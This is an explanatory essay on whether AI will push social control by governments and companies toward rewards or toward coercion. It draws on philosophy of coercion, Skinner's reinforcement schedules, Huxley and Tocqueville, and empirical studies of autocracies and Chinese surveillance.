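# Reward-based rather than coercive social control enabled by AI

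## What it means to control people by reward

Social control means the ways groups, companies and governments get people to behave as they want. They can threaten people with fines, dismissal or prison, or reward them with things they like, such as money, a shorter queue, a good story, praise or company. Political scientists long wrote mostly about threats. One of them, David Baldwin, complained in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that his colleagues had said little about rewards, and pointed out that a leading encyclopedia of the social sciences had an index entry for "threat" but none for "promise". Artificial intelligence makes rewards a more important subject, because software can now watch people, predict their behavior and please them individually.

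Control, in the broad sense, means making people more likely to do one thing rather than another. Reward-based control does this by making the wanted behaviour profitable, pleasant or easier. Coercion does it by threatening to make people worse off than their baseline, which is what they would have, or are entitled to, if the controller did nothing. Philosophers often define coercion a little more broadly. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* includes physical force, which moves or confines a body without requiring the person to decide anything. Threats resemble rewards more closely than physical force does, since threats and rewards both work by changing what a person chooses.

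### The baseline test

Threats and offers can have the same grammatical form. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2014 edition) distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the person likes less with what would have happened without the proposal. A robber who tells a passer-by that he will hurt her unless she hands over her purse is making a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off than if he had never approached her. A travel agent who tells a customer that she gets a holiday only if she pays is making an offer, because refusing would leave her where she already was.

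In an invented city, everyone pays €100 a month for heating. The city starts to score residents on sorting their rubbish and paying bills on time, and offers heating at €80 to anyone with a good score. This is an offer, because residents without a good score still pay the €100 they were paying before. Three winters later, nearly everyone qualifies and households budget for €80. The city now lists €80 as the normal price and warns that anyone whose score drops will pay €100. The two prices and the rule tying them to the score are the same, but the offer has become a threat because a resident who loses the lower price is now €20 worse off than she expects to be.

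Baldwin defined rewards and punishments relative to what a person expects when the attempt at influence begins. Today's reward, he wrote, may therefore prepare the ground for tomorrow's threat. Under this definition, withholding a reward hurts only someone who was expecting it. This answers the old argument that rewards and punishments can't be distinguished because a promise to reward obedience always implies a threat to withhold the reward. An employer who says "no bonus unless you work hard today" is threatening his staff if he says it the day before the customary Christmas bonus, but not if he says it the day after.

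A controller can also make people worse off first, then offer their old position back as a reward. Baldwin's example is a man who rocks a boat and offers to stop if his companion will row. The city could do the same by raising everyone's heating price from the normal €100 to €120, then "rewarding" good scorers with a price of €100. If it instead charged good scorers €80 and bad scorers €120, it would be making what philosophers call a "throffer". Under the encyclopedia's procedure, a throffer counts as a threat because one of its outcomes leaves people worse off than normal.

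"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. Residents in the third winter would prefer €80, so on his view the city is threatening them.

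Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, thought expectations too unstable to separate threats from offers. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) relates his objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made a poorer offer. Perhaps the same is true of the city, if nobody has a right to subsidised heat. The comparison seems weaker if the city owns the only pipes, because the merchant's customers can shop elsewhere. Several philosophers include the lack of alternatives in their definitions of coercion. For David Zimmerman, even an attractive offer can coerce if the person making it is blocking better alternatives, as the city would be if it banned private boilers. Alan Wertheimer requires both that the proposal would leave people worse off than they ought to be and that they have no reasonable choice except to give in. With €20 at stake,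 a pensioner in January might meet the second condition where a well-paid engineer would not. So calling a proposal a "reward" or a "threat" means little until one knows its date, the alternatives and the baseline used. There is a further dispute about whether an offer that people gladly accept can still wrong them.

### Reinforcement and its schedules

Behavioural psychologists avoid arguments about entitlement by counting what people and animals do. They define reinforcement as a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who wanted to design whole communities around this principle, explained in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that positive reinforcers, such as food or water, strengthen behaviour when they are presented, while negative reinforcers, such as a loud noise or extreme cold, strengthen it when they are removed. Negative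 reinforcement is therefore different from punishment, which Skinner defined in *Recent Issues* as presenting a negative reinforcer or removing a positive one. The city's discount is positive reinforcement if it gets residents to sort more rubbish. Lifting a surcharge once they sort it would be negative reinforcement, and taking away an established discount is punishment.

Expectation plays a similar role in neuroscientific accounts of reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026) summarises the standard account, in which certain dopamine neurons fire more when a reward exceeds expectation, do not change their firing when it matches expectation, and fire less when it fails to come. Researchers still dispute how much of the dopamine signal this account explains, but it fits the experience of people who no longer enjoy a perk long after they got it but would still be hurt to lose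 it.

How often a reward comes matters as much as what it is. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that settles which responses earn something. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) Skinner described hungry pigeons pecking a lit disc for grain under four such rules:

- **Fixed interval:** the first peck after, say, ten minutes pays. The birds idled after each meal and sped up as the next came due.
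- **Variable interval:** the waiting time changes at random. The birds pecked at a steady rate.
- **Fixed ratio:** every 210th peck pays, much as piecework pays a factory hand. The birds worked fast and paused after eating.
- **Variable ratio:** the number of pecks changes at random around an average. Skinner called this the heart of all gambling systems. It yields very high activity for little return, and animals will even work at a net loss.

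Behaviour that has been rewarded only occasionally also continues after the rewards stop. Skinner disconnected the feeder of a pigeon that had long been fed once every 900 pecks, and the bird pecked 73,000 times in the next four and a half hours. Because that ratio was fixed, the example shows that infrequent rewards can produce persistence without being random. Still, Cesarano singles out variable-ratio schedules, in which the number of responses needed for a reward varies, as making behaviour especially resistant to extinction (fading once the reward stops).

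The simplest explanation for this effect of uncertainty, which *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* sets out, is that intermittent reward makes it hard to notice when reward has ended. If a slot machine pays on every pull, a player can notice a change at the first miss. If it pays at random on one pull in twenty, a run of twenty misses has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, even when the machine is working normally. The probability of an unbroken run of misses doesn't fall below 5 per cent until the 59th pull. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a related explanation, which counts the expected rewards a player has missed rather than the attempts made. On the one-in-twenty machine, a player has to pull twenty times without winning to miss one expected reward.

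People often apply this finding to social media too hastily. Likes and replies do arrive at unpredictable times, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) cautions that no direct evidence establishes that recommendation algorithms follow a variable-ratio schedule. Rewards can also backfire. Cesarano cites a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which tangible rewards for a task reduced people's willingness to do it freely, though later work suggests that the effect depends on how closely the reward is tied to the behaviour. Residents who sorted their rubbish out of civic feeling before they got a discount for it might stop once the discount ends.

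### The tactics rulers already use

Governments combined these methods long before computers. *Political Control* (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent, 2022) reviews research on how governments do this, most of it about authoritarian states. It defines political control as tactics that leaders design to secure widespread compliance and keep resistance low. It sorts the tactics by how violent they are and by whether they work on material things (bodily safety, money, goods) or immaterial ones (belonging, emotions, worldviews).

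| | Violent | Nonviolent |
|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Repression: police arrest or beat opponents | Coercive distribution: a Hungarian mayor threatens to cut people from a paid work programme unless they back his candidate |
| **Immaterial** | Repression by extension: Tunisia's government arrested the brothers of activists in hiding, to draw the activists out | Indoctrination and infiltration: a new school curriculum in China raised students' trust in officials; Kenyan officials win compliance through local friendships |

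Control can be coercive without being violent. The Hungarian mayor uses no violence, but he is threatening his voters because they were counting on that income. The examples in the review can instead be sorted into threats and rewards, each either material or immaterial. The mayor's threat is material. Material rewards include co-optation, in which a ruler uses benefits to win the support or silence of people who might oppose him, as when opposition politicians accept seats in a powerless parliament along with business opportunities. Social sanctions, such as shunning, are immaterial threats, and the sense of acceptance that schools attach to loyalty is an immaterial reward.

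A benefit can also become a means of coercion, as in the heating case. In Russia and other post-Communist countries, secure state jobs make middle-class employees less likely to protest or support democratic reform, without anyone needing to mention dismissal. Other governments give farmers land but withhold the legal title, so they can take the land back. According to Hassan and colleagues, researchers who study such programmes argue that dependence on the state for land or housing makes a regime's later threats more credible.

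### Who is doing the controlling

That review covers only states, but companies could also control people by reward. A state can imprison people as well as pay them, and it usually wants its opponents to keep quiet. A company can seldom use force, but it can withdraw a wage, an account or a discount. It mostly wants work, purchases or attention from people who may be able to leave.

Processes that nobody directs can also reinforce behaviour. Suppose a dozen video apps compete for people's evenings, and each keeps whichever version of its feed holds viewers longest. After some years people sleep less and see their friends less, though no manager chose that result. By the usual definition such a process cannot coerce, because, as Kiener notes, almost all theorists hold that only a person or group can do so. Anyone who counts undirected processes together with governments will therefore find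 that reward predominates, partly because of how coercion is defined.

### What AI adds

A controller can reward only the acts it observes. The chance that it observes a given act, called the monitoring probability, used to depend on people, such as the members of Cuba's neighbourhood committees or the informants of East Germany's secret police. The East German informants cost significantly more to recruit in towns with freer media. Software that analyses camera footage, payments and messages can do much of this monitoring for far less money.

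Prediction can help set the size of a reward, because obeying a rule takes more effort, money or discomfort for some people than for others. A city that offers everyone a €20 discount for sorting their rubbish overpays residents who would have done it for €5 and fails to persuade those who would want €40. A model trained on past behaviour can estimate how much each resident would want. It can also help match the type of reward to the person, with cheaper heating for one resident and concert tickets or a faster permit for another, and deliver it at once, which generally teaches better than a delayed reward. Engineers already borrow from the pigeon work when they design incentives. *BEP-IM* (2026), a reward scheme for gathering data from vehicles, draws on the same four schedules.

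The largest change may be that AI can reward people through conversation. Praise, sympathy and company used to require another person, so rulers who wanted to govern through affection needed well-liked local officials. A chatbot can offer something similar to millions of people at any hour, although it is not yet clear how much they will value a machine's approval.

The same tools can support coercion as well as reward. A camera that confirms a resident's recycling can also identify her at a demonstration, and a model that estimates what reward she would need to comply can also estimate how likely she is to protest. China's main poverty programme, *dibao*, already supports poor families while helping the state to identify and head off protest. Greater use of rewards also need not reduce repression. Hassan and colleagues report that regimes with institutions for co-optation tend to repress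 less, but they leave open whether rulers generally substitute one tactic for the other or use them together. One study they cite found that officials embedded themselves in areas that supported the government and turned to repression in areas that opposed it.

Anyone who claims that AI favours reward over coercion has to specify whether the choice is a government's, a company's or nobody's. They also have to name the behaviour, since perks may influence recycling, shopping or an evening's viewing but would never win over a committed dissident. Finally, they need to compare a controller with AI to the same controller without it, to see whether rewards account for more of the control relative to threats or whether both simply grow.

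## The view that control will come through gratification

Since the nineteenth century, several writers have predicted that rulers would come to govern people mainly by pleasing them. The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville published an early version of this prediction in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He wrote that Roman emperors could take a man's property or life on a whim, but their violence fell on few people and left most of daily life alone. He expected despotism in democratic nations to reach much further but be much gentler, and to "degrade men without tormenting them". A government elected by isolated, comfort-loving citizens would look after their safety, pleasures and inheritances until they lost the habit of deciding anything.

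Tocqueville worried most about obedience in small matters. People might resist an order to go to war, but they wouldn't resist a thousand minor arrangements, which would wear down their will a little every day. Voters could tell themselves that they had at least picked their own guardians. His gentle state covers society with petty rules as well as offering rewards. These rules rarely force anyone to act but constantly stop people from acting. He didn't think this outcome was inevitable, and he hoped that a free press, private associations and independent courts would hold it back.

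In *Brave New World* (1932), the English novelist Aldous Huxley gave a reason why rulers might prefer pleasure to force. In the novel's past, a government orders every citizen to consume a yearly quota of goods. People refuse in huge numbers and go back to nature and books. The authorities machine-gun eight hundred "Simple Lifers" and gas two thousand readers at the British Museum, then conclude that force doesn't work. They turn instead to conditioning infants, teaching slogans to sleeping children and handing out soma, a drug that gives pleasure without a hangover. By the time of the story, the World Controller Mustapha Mond boasts that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". The second half matters as much as the first, because rulers who shape desires don't have to satisfy every desire people might otherwise have had.

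Huxley's Mond keeps the majority content with rewards, but he still bans Shakespeare and coerces the few people whom rewards don't satisfy. He exiles people with independent ideas to remote islands, and he supposes that without the islands he would have to kill them.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a party that rules by surveillance, torture and fear. Huxley told Orwell in a letter that October, *1984 v a brave new world*, that he doubted such a policy could go on indefinitely. He thought rulers would find "less arduous and wasteful ways of governing" and would discover within a generation that infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis were more efficient than clubs and prisons. His forecast was wrong, at least about the methods.

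Nine years later, in *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) put more weight on methods that were already widespread. He took research on animal behaviour to show that punishment stops an act only temporarily, whereas rewards change behaviour more lastingly and without the harm punishment causes. He thought the Soviet Union was halfway to control by reward, because it paid its engineers and scientists handsomely and left them fairly free within their professions, but still controlled poorer workers mainly by punishment. In the West, newspapers, radio, television and cinema fed what he called "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions". His predictions about world politics were much less reliable. He thought it "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years every overpopulated poor country would be under totalitarian rule, but Indians voted out their government in 1977.

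### Why rewards might escape notice

Huxley had asserted that rewards work better than punishment. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, tried to explain why rewards also cause less trouble. People under threat try to escape or fight back. Slaves run away, and citizens emigrate or overthrow their government. Writers have long encouraged them with what Skinner called the "literature of freedom": pamphlets, manifestos and speeches that teach people to recognise and resist a tyrant. But these writers mostly treated freedom as a feeling, so their readers learn to look for misery and are poorly prepared for a controller who makes them feel good.

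Skinner's best example is a state lottery. If a government raises money through heavy taxes, some people move away and others vote it out of office. Raising the same sum through a lottery provokes neither reaction. The only people who object are those who disapprove of gambling, and they seldom buy tickets.

Skinner still thought rewards could be harmful, because a reward can bring harm later, when the person no longer connects the two. For example, a government might provide sport, gambling and alcohol to keep people from leaving, so that it can still punish them. He also thought that slavery "so well designed that it does not breed revolt is the real threat". But he didn't think people should try to live without control. He argued that their surroundings shape their behaviour whatever they do, so they should design those surroundings well and judge each form of control by all its consequences.

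Skinner therefore recommended something close to what Huxley feared: a society in which experts arrange for people to want to behave well. Huxley nonetheless spoke kindly of *Walden Two*, Skinner's 1948 novel about a happy, scientifically organised commune. But he thought that people can't become fully human without freedom, so even a harmless and happy servitude would be a loss, whereas Skinner saw nothing to complain about in control that never harmed anyone. Huxley also distrusted the designers, and wanted to know who would "engineer the engineers". Skinner admitted that benevolence doesn't guarantee that people will use power well, so his programme is hard to recommend without some way of checking whoever runs it.

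Skinner's laboratory results can't settle that dispute. The linguist Noam Chomsky, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1971, separated Skinner's experiments on conditioning from his speculations about human society and questioned whether the speculations were scientific. Experiments with pigeons show that rewards change behaviour, but they can't show whether people would notice or resent whoever was handing out the rewards.

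### Who would be in charge

Tocqueville and Huxley mostly imagined governments controlling people through gratification, but Neil Postman, an American media critic, thought the same result could happen without anyone planning it. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), he argued that television had turned news, politics, religion and even teaching into entertainment, and that this was eroding Americans' ability to follow a serious argument. He believed Huxley had understood America's future better than Orwell, because a government doesn't need to ban books that nobody wants to read.

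Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, describes companies as the ones exercising control. *The Surveillance Threat Is Not What Orwell Imagined* (Zuboff, 2019) contrasts totalitarian power, which uses murder and terror to take possession of people's souls, with what she calls instrumentarian power. Companies with instrumentarian power track people through their devices and steer what they do, but don't care what they believe. Her example is *Pokémon Go*, a 2016 phone game that sends players around real towns. McDonald's, Starbucks and other businesses paid for each visitor the game brought them, and she writes that the players didn't know they were being herded. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) traces this kind of power back to Skinner, who pointed out in 1953 that casino owners could "improve" gambling machines by having them pay out only when a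 customer was playing exceptionally fast.

Pleasure plays a smaller part in her account than in Huxley's. The game attracts the players, but the company's power comes from watching them secretly and cueing them at the right moment. Some of her evidence is weak. She writes that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica showed that companies' methods could shape political behaviour, but there is little evidence that the firm changed many votes.

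Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who works in Germany, gives people a larger part in their own control. In *Psychopolitics*, first published in German in 2014, he argues that power used to discipline people with orders and prohibitions but now takes a friendly form. It invites them to share, compete and improve themselves, and they exploit themselves while feeling free. He uses the "like" button as a symbol of this. Han's account is more an interpretation than a hypothesis, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it, because he could treat even people's feeling of freedom as a sign that they are being controlled.

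### The argument step by step

These writers disagree about who does the controlling, but most of what they say can be fitted into one argument:

1. People resist rewards less than they resist threats.
2. They find it harder to recognise rewards as control.
3. They seek rewards out, whereas they try to avoid threats.
4. AI lets a controller fit rewards to each person.
5. Controllers tend to adopt whatever gets them compliance with the least trouble.
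6. So, as AI improves, rewards will make up a growing share of control.

Premise 1 can be tested. A city could offer some households €20 off their heating for sorting their rubbish, threaten others with a €20 surcharge for not sorting it, and count the complaints and refusals in each group. There is rougher historical evidence on extreme coercion. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) cites research by Sutton, Butcher and Svensson on 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to an unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. It reports that the violence led to more domestic protest in 30 per cent of the cases and to defections from the security forces in 17 per cent. Violence is therefore risky for a ruler, but it usually doesn't backfire in either of these ways.

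If Baldwin was right about expectations, the premise holds only while the rewards keep coming. Huxley saw this too. He compared people who give up liberty for comfort to dodos that have given up flying, and predicted that they would clamour for their wings again whenever "the rations are reduced". The argument does not account for what a ruler would have to spend to keep supplying the rewards.

Premise 2 is the hardest to test, because anyone who believes it can treat a lack of complaints as proof that people haven't noticed the influence. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning rewards at random, measuring how much behaviour changes, and then asking people what they think affected them. The closest evidence Guriev and Treisman cite is about censorship in China. Users look for ways around the block when the government blocks a website outright, but not when it only makes information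 slower or more awkward to find. People seem to put up with control they can't see, though this case didn't involve rewards.

Premise 3 looks safe, since people plainly seek out rewards and not penalties, but it does not show that a reward will make them obey. Everyone in Huxley's novel, including anyone plotting against the Controllers, can go to the "feelies", films that the audience can also feel. A reward that goes to loyal and disloyal people alike may take up their evenings, but it gives them no particular reason to obey. Whether taking up their evenings is enough to control them is a question for experiments on entertainment.

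Premise 4 would answer Tocqueville's practical objection that no ancient ruler could have directed every subject personally, partly because the ruler lacked the information. To test whether AI removes that limit, a company or a city could spend the same budget on personalised rewards for one group and identical rewards for another, then compare how the groups behave. Even if personalised rewards clearly worked better, this would not establish that control will come through gratification, because a controller could use the same information to personalise threats.

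That leaves premise 5, the claim about what controllers choose. Here there is a good deal of evidence, at least for governments.

### Recent autocrats have used less open violence

Guriev and Treisman built a dataset of leaders who first came to power after 1945 and then governed a non-democracy for at least five years in a row. They classed a country as a non-democracy if it scored below 6 on Polity, a widely used scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). They used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, histories and newspapers, to estimate how many nonviolent people each leader's agents had killed for political reasons up to 2015. They counted executions, assassinations, deaths of political prisoners in custody and shootings of unarmed protesters, but not deaths in two-sided fighting. They also recorded political prisoners and allegations of torture, and grouped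 the leaders by the decade in which they took office.

| Share of leaders with | Earlier leaders | Leaders who took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing political prisoners | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

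Fewer civil wars don't explain the fall in killings. Among leaders who had faced no civil war or major insurgency and had left office within ten years, Guriev and Treisman found that the share with more than ten killings a year fell from 61 per cent for the 1970s group to 17 per cent for the 2000s group. Better reporting probably hides part of the decline, since human rights groups now catch abuses they would once have missed. The counts are rough, but good enough to distinguish a ruler who kills thousands from one who kills a handful. There are terrible exceptions, such as Bashar al-Assad in Syria, whose government killed nearly 1,500 people a year by the same measure.

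The figures fit the argument's claim that rulers will give up open violence when they can manage without it, but they don't show that AI contributed to this change. Most of the change happened among leaders who took office before 2010, long before chatbots or cheap automated surveillance. Guriev and Treisman mainly credit the spread of education, which makes a population harder to terrorise, along with the end of the Cold War, human rights campaigns and new information technology.

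### What replaced the violence

Guriev and Treisman's explanation is more about deception than reward. Their "informational autocrats" stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) sets out the formal model, in which a ruler may be competent or incompetent. A small, well-informed elite knows which. Everyone else has to guess from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to tell them, and they overthrow a ruler they judge incompetent. To stay in power, the ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence.

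The rewards in this model go to the elite. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, paid television stations bribes of a million dollars or more for favourable coverage. In the model, this money comes out of what the ruler could have spent on living standards, so the public gets less than it would if the government spent everything on public welfare. Huxley's Controllers, by contrast, give the public the comforts that keep it quiet.

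Guriev and Treisman tested the idea of deception with the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used university education as a rough indicator of membership in the informed elite. In countries with a free press, graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. Under heavy censorship, graduates were up to 8 percentage points less likely to say so. Graduates in authoritarian states also approved less of their leaders than non-graduates did, although they were more satisfied with their lives. That last result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which comfort leads to support, at least among the educated.

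The same paper compares word counts from the speeches of five informational autocrats, seven overt dictators and six democratic leaders. Words related to violence made up 0.51 per cent of the informational autocrats' speeches and 1.41 per cent of the dictators'. The informational autocrats spoke more than the dictators about economic performance (2.28 against 0.99 per cent) and public services (0.58 against 0.12 per cent). Overall, they sounded much like the democrats. Gratification plays some part here, since these rulers at least promise people a better life, but word counts don't show whether they provide one, or whether citizens have to be loyal to get it.

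Much of the rest is still coercion, but it relies on threats and punishments that involve little bloodshed and are harder for outsiders to see. Raúl Castro's government in Cuba held dissidents for a few days at a time, whereas his brother Fidel's had jailed some for more than ten years. Other governments take away critics' jobs, housing, university places or passports, or prosecute opponents for unrelated offences, in one case illegal elk hunting. Lee Kuan Yew, the long-serving prime minister of Singapore, recalled ending a student sit-in by shutting off the water and electricity and warning the parents about dysentery.

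Some of this pressure has grown. Among elections in non-democracies in which an opposition could stand, the share with allegations that the state had harassed opposition candidates rose from 29 to 45 per cent between the early 1990s and 2012. Allegations of media bias in favour of the incumbent rose from 35 to 58 per cent. Open killing and mass imprisonment became rarer, while propaganda and quieter forms of coercion became more common. The dataset can't show whether rewards also became more common, because it doesn't record which benefits each government gave, to whom, and whether people lost them for disloyalty.

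### Returns to open repression

Even the decline in violence may be less secure than it looked. Guriev and Treisman noted in 2019 that Turkey might have reverted to overt dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016, after which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government detained tens of thousands of people. Since then, two of their main examples have also moved toward overt dictatorship. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to "discredit" the army, and police detained thousands of anti-war protesters. In Venezuela, the government of Hugo Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, arrested about two thousand people after the disputed election of 2024.

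Critics of the theory have pointed to Russia above all. Guriev and Treisman's book *Spin Dictators* came out weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they agreed that Vladimir Putin had gone back to ruling by fear, which they regard as a sign that his earlier methods had stopped working. Their 2019 paper had allowed for such reversals. A ruler who depends on looking competent is in trouble when the economy shrinks, because workers who have lost their jobs know it whatever they see on television. Growth is also dangerous for him, because it produces more educated people whom he has to bribe or censor. Guriev and Treisman expect continued modernisation to lead to democracy in the long run, but they accept that countries can slide backward.

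This is a fair reply, although it makes the theory harder to refute, because both gentle rule and a return to terror now fit it. It is also a problem for the view that control will come through gratification, because these rulers kept their police and prisons while they governed more gently, and could quickly turn back to them once popularity became too hard to maintain. A few such cases would be enough to change the figures. Only 32 leaders in the dataset took office in the 2000s, and the 16 per cent who had held more than 1,000 political prisoners are five people. If five more of the 32 held that many in any year, the share would double.

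## The view that AI makes repression the cheaper choice

A ruler who governs by popularity has to keep providing economic growth, public services or propaganda. The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that dictators spend on these partly because they don't know which citizens are dangerous to them. If software can identify those few people, dictators can punish them and spend less on everyone else. Xu expects rulers to move from reward to punishment as their methods improve, the opposite of what Huxley expected.

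### Why rulers buy off people they can't identify

In Xu's theory, a dictator wants to stop protests before they begin. He can use benefits or repression, and he can direct either at the whole population or at particular people.

| | The whole population | Particular people |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | Hospitals, pensions and schools win over moderate opponents, even if the ruler doesn't know who they are | The cost rises with each person the ruler pays, and they may take the money and protest anyway |
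| **Repression** | Mass violence can cause a backlash, foreign sanctions and splits in the elite | Detaining or harassing organisers costs little, but the ruler has to know who they are |

Xu argues that stable dictatorships without large oil or mineral revenues seldom rely on mass violence or personal payoffs for everyday control. Buying off a committed opponent can cost far more than imprisoning him. Favours for some people also anger their neighbours, who may protest to get the same treatment. Neither side can trust the other, because the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed.

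That leaves public goods and targeted repression. The choice between them depends on how well the ruler can tell radicals, who would organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. In a hypothetical county of 500,000 people, 200 radicals and 50,000 moderates hide their opinions from the police. Officials can't tell them apart, so they build a hospital. It doesn't win over the radicals, but it dissuades enough moderates from protesting that the radicals can't gather a crowd. Then the police get software that reads messages and travel bookings and correctly identifies 150 of the radicals. Once officials can detain or intimidate those 150, the moderates have few people left to organise them, however discontented they are, and officials no longer need the hospital to keep order.

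So Xu predicts that better digital surveillance will increase targeted repression and reduce general benefits. Targeted repression can still affect many people. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated the list to officials with a program called Maisanta. Xu cites research which found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

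### What changed under China's Golden Shield

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998 to make the police more effective. The first phase mainly set up population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. When a petitioner on a police blacklist books a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras, under a programme called the 3111 Initiative.

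Xu compared roughly 2,800 counties, some of which got these systems before others. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures (the level of government above the county) for their first-phase work. Xu takes this as a sign that they had finished that work by 2005, ahead of about 280 others. The cameras came in three waves, to about 50 counties in 2008, 130 in 2010 and 470 in 2012. This staggered timing makes the camera study the stronger of the two, because an unrelated event in any one year is less likely to explain the result.

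Xu's main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in counties without the system from the change in counties with it. If police spending rises by 40 per cent with the system and by 30 per cent without it, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The method assumes that spending in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the system, and Xu found that it had done so fairly closely in earlier years.

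By this method, counties with the first-phase system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts after 2005 than they would have without it. A second model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives an increase of 3.6 per cent. Xu treats these two figures as upper and lower limits because, if either model is right, the other's estimate is off in a known direction. A third method, which gives more weight to comparison counties with a similar history, puts the increase at 6.9 per cent.

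Xu measured arrests using the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's list of political prisoners, which has 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017. Once their cameras were working, pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more people a year than the comparison counties. The average for all counties was 0.13, so the increase is proportionally large, but it amounts to only about 60 people a year across all 660 pilot counties. Small numbers fit the theory, in which the police only need to remove organisers, but they also mean that a few dozen unreported cases could change the estimate. The effect remains when Xu leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are much more common.

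Spending on welfare and agriculture kept rising in counties with the first-phase system, but more slowly than elsewhere, while education spending showed no clear difference. Xu doubts that the police had simply used up the money, because the shortfall in benefits was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending. These counties also had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than the comparison suggests they would have had without the system, though the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not detectably change.

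### How far the Chinese evidence goes

Some of Xu's measures only loosely match the concepts in the theory. Security budgets pay for catching burglars as well as dissidents. The prisoner list omits unreported cases. Xu also uses harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign of public spending on agriculture, and finds smaller harvests in counties with cameras. Xu's model adjusts for population and for agricultural and industrial output, but urbanization might still lead a county both to get cameras and to grow less cotton.

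The results also cover short periods. The spending figures stop in 2007, only two years after the first group of prefectures finished. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people on average than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but has no data to test either idea. The remaining counties may also have installed their own cameras by then, since the pilots were meant as a demonstration for them.

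All of this happened before generative AI, and the first phase relied on databases and keyword searches. The study shows how officials behaved when they got better information, but offers little evidence of what they would do with a tool that can also hand out rewards. Xu could not rule out that some counties had started to replace general welfare with benefits for selected individuals.

The theory assumes that personal rewards are too expensive for everyday use, but AI may weaken each of the reasons Xu gives. Software can fit the size of a reward to each person and deliver it privately, so that neighbours don't see it and demand the same. It can also pay in small instalments that end when the person stops cooperating, so neither side has to trust the other with much. Some rewards, such as a chatbot's company, cost very little per person. Committed revolutionaries would still be expensive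 to win over, but rulers could gain another way to quieten moderates. They would then need general benefits less, as Xu predicts, but would replace them with personal rewards as well as arrests. Whether rewards or arrests cost less depends on how many people the ruler has to pay and how many he has to punish.

### Facial recognition and the price of policing

More recent evidence concerns facial recognition, which is AI in the ordinary sense. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

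Police buy facial recognition where people protest, so the places with the most of it would tend to have a lot of unrest even if it were very effective. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works. To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues identified local weather conditions, such as thunder and rain, that made unrest more or less likely when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more of the technology. One extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and the combination of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

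Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the effect arose simply because prefectures with more AI were richer or better governed. But the estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in the simplest model it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their study measures unrest, not welfare benefits, so it supports Xu's claim that surveillance makes repression more effective but doesn't test whether repression then replaces welfare.

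The savings might come from police staffing. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. These purchases may also help the technology keep improving. Two years after winning a first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, AI firms had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many of the new products were for commercial customers.

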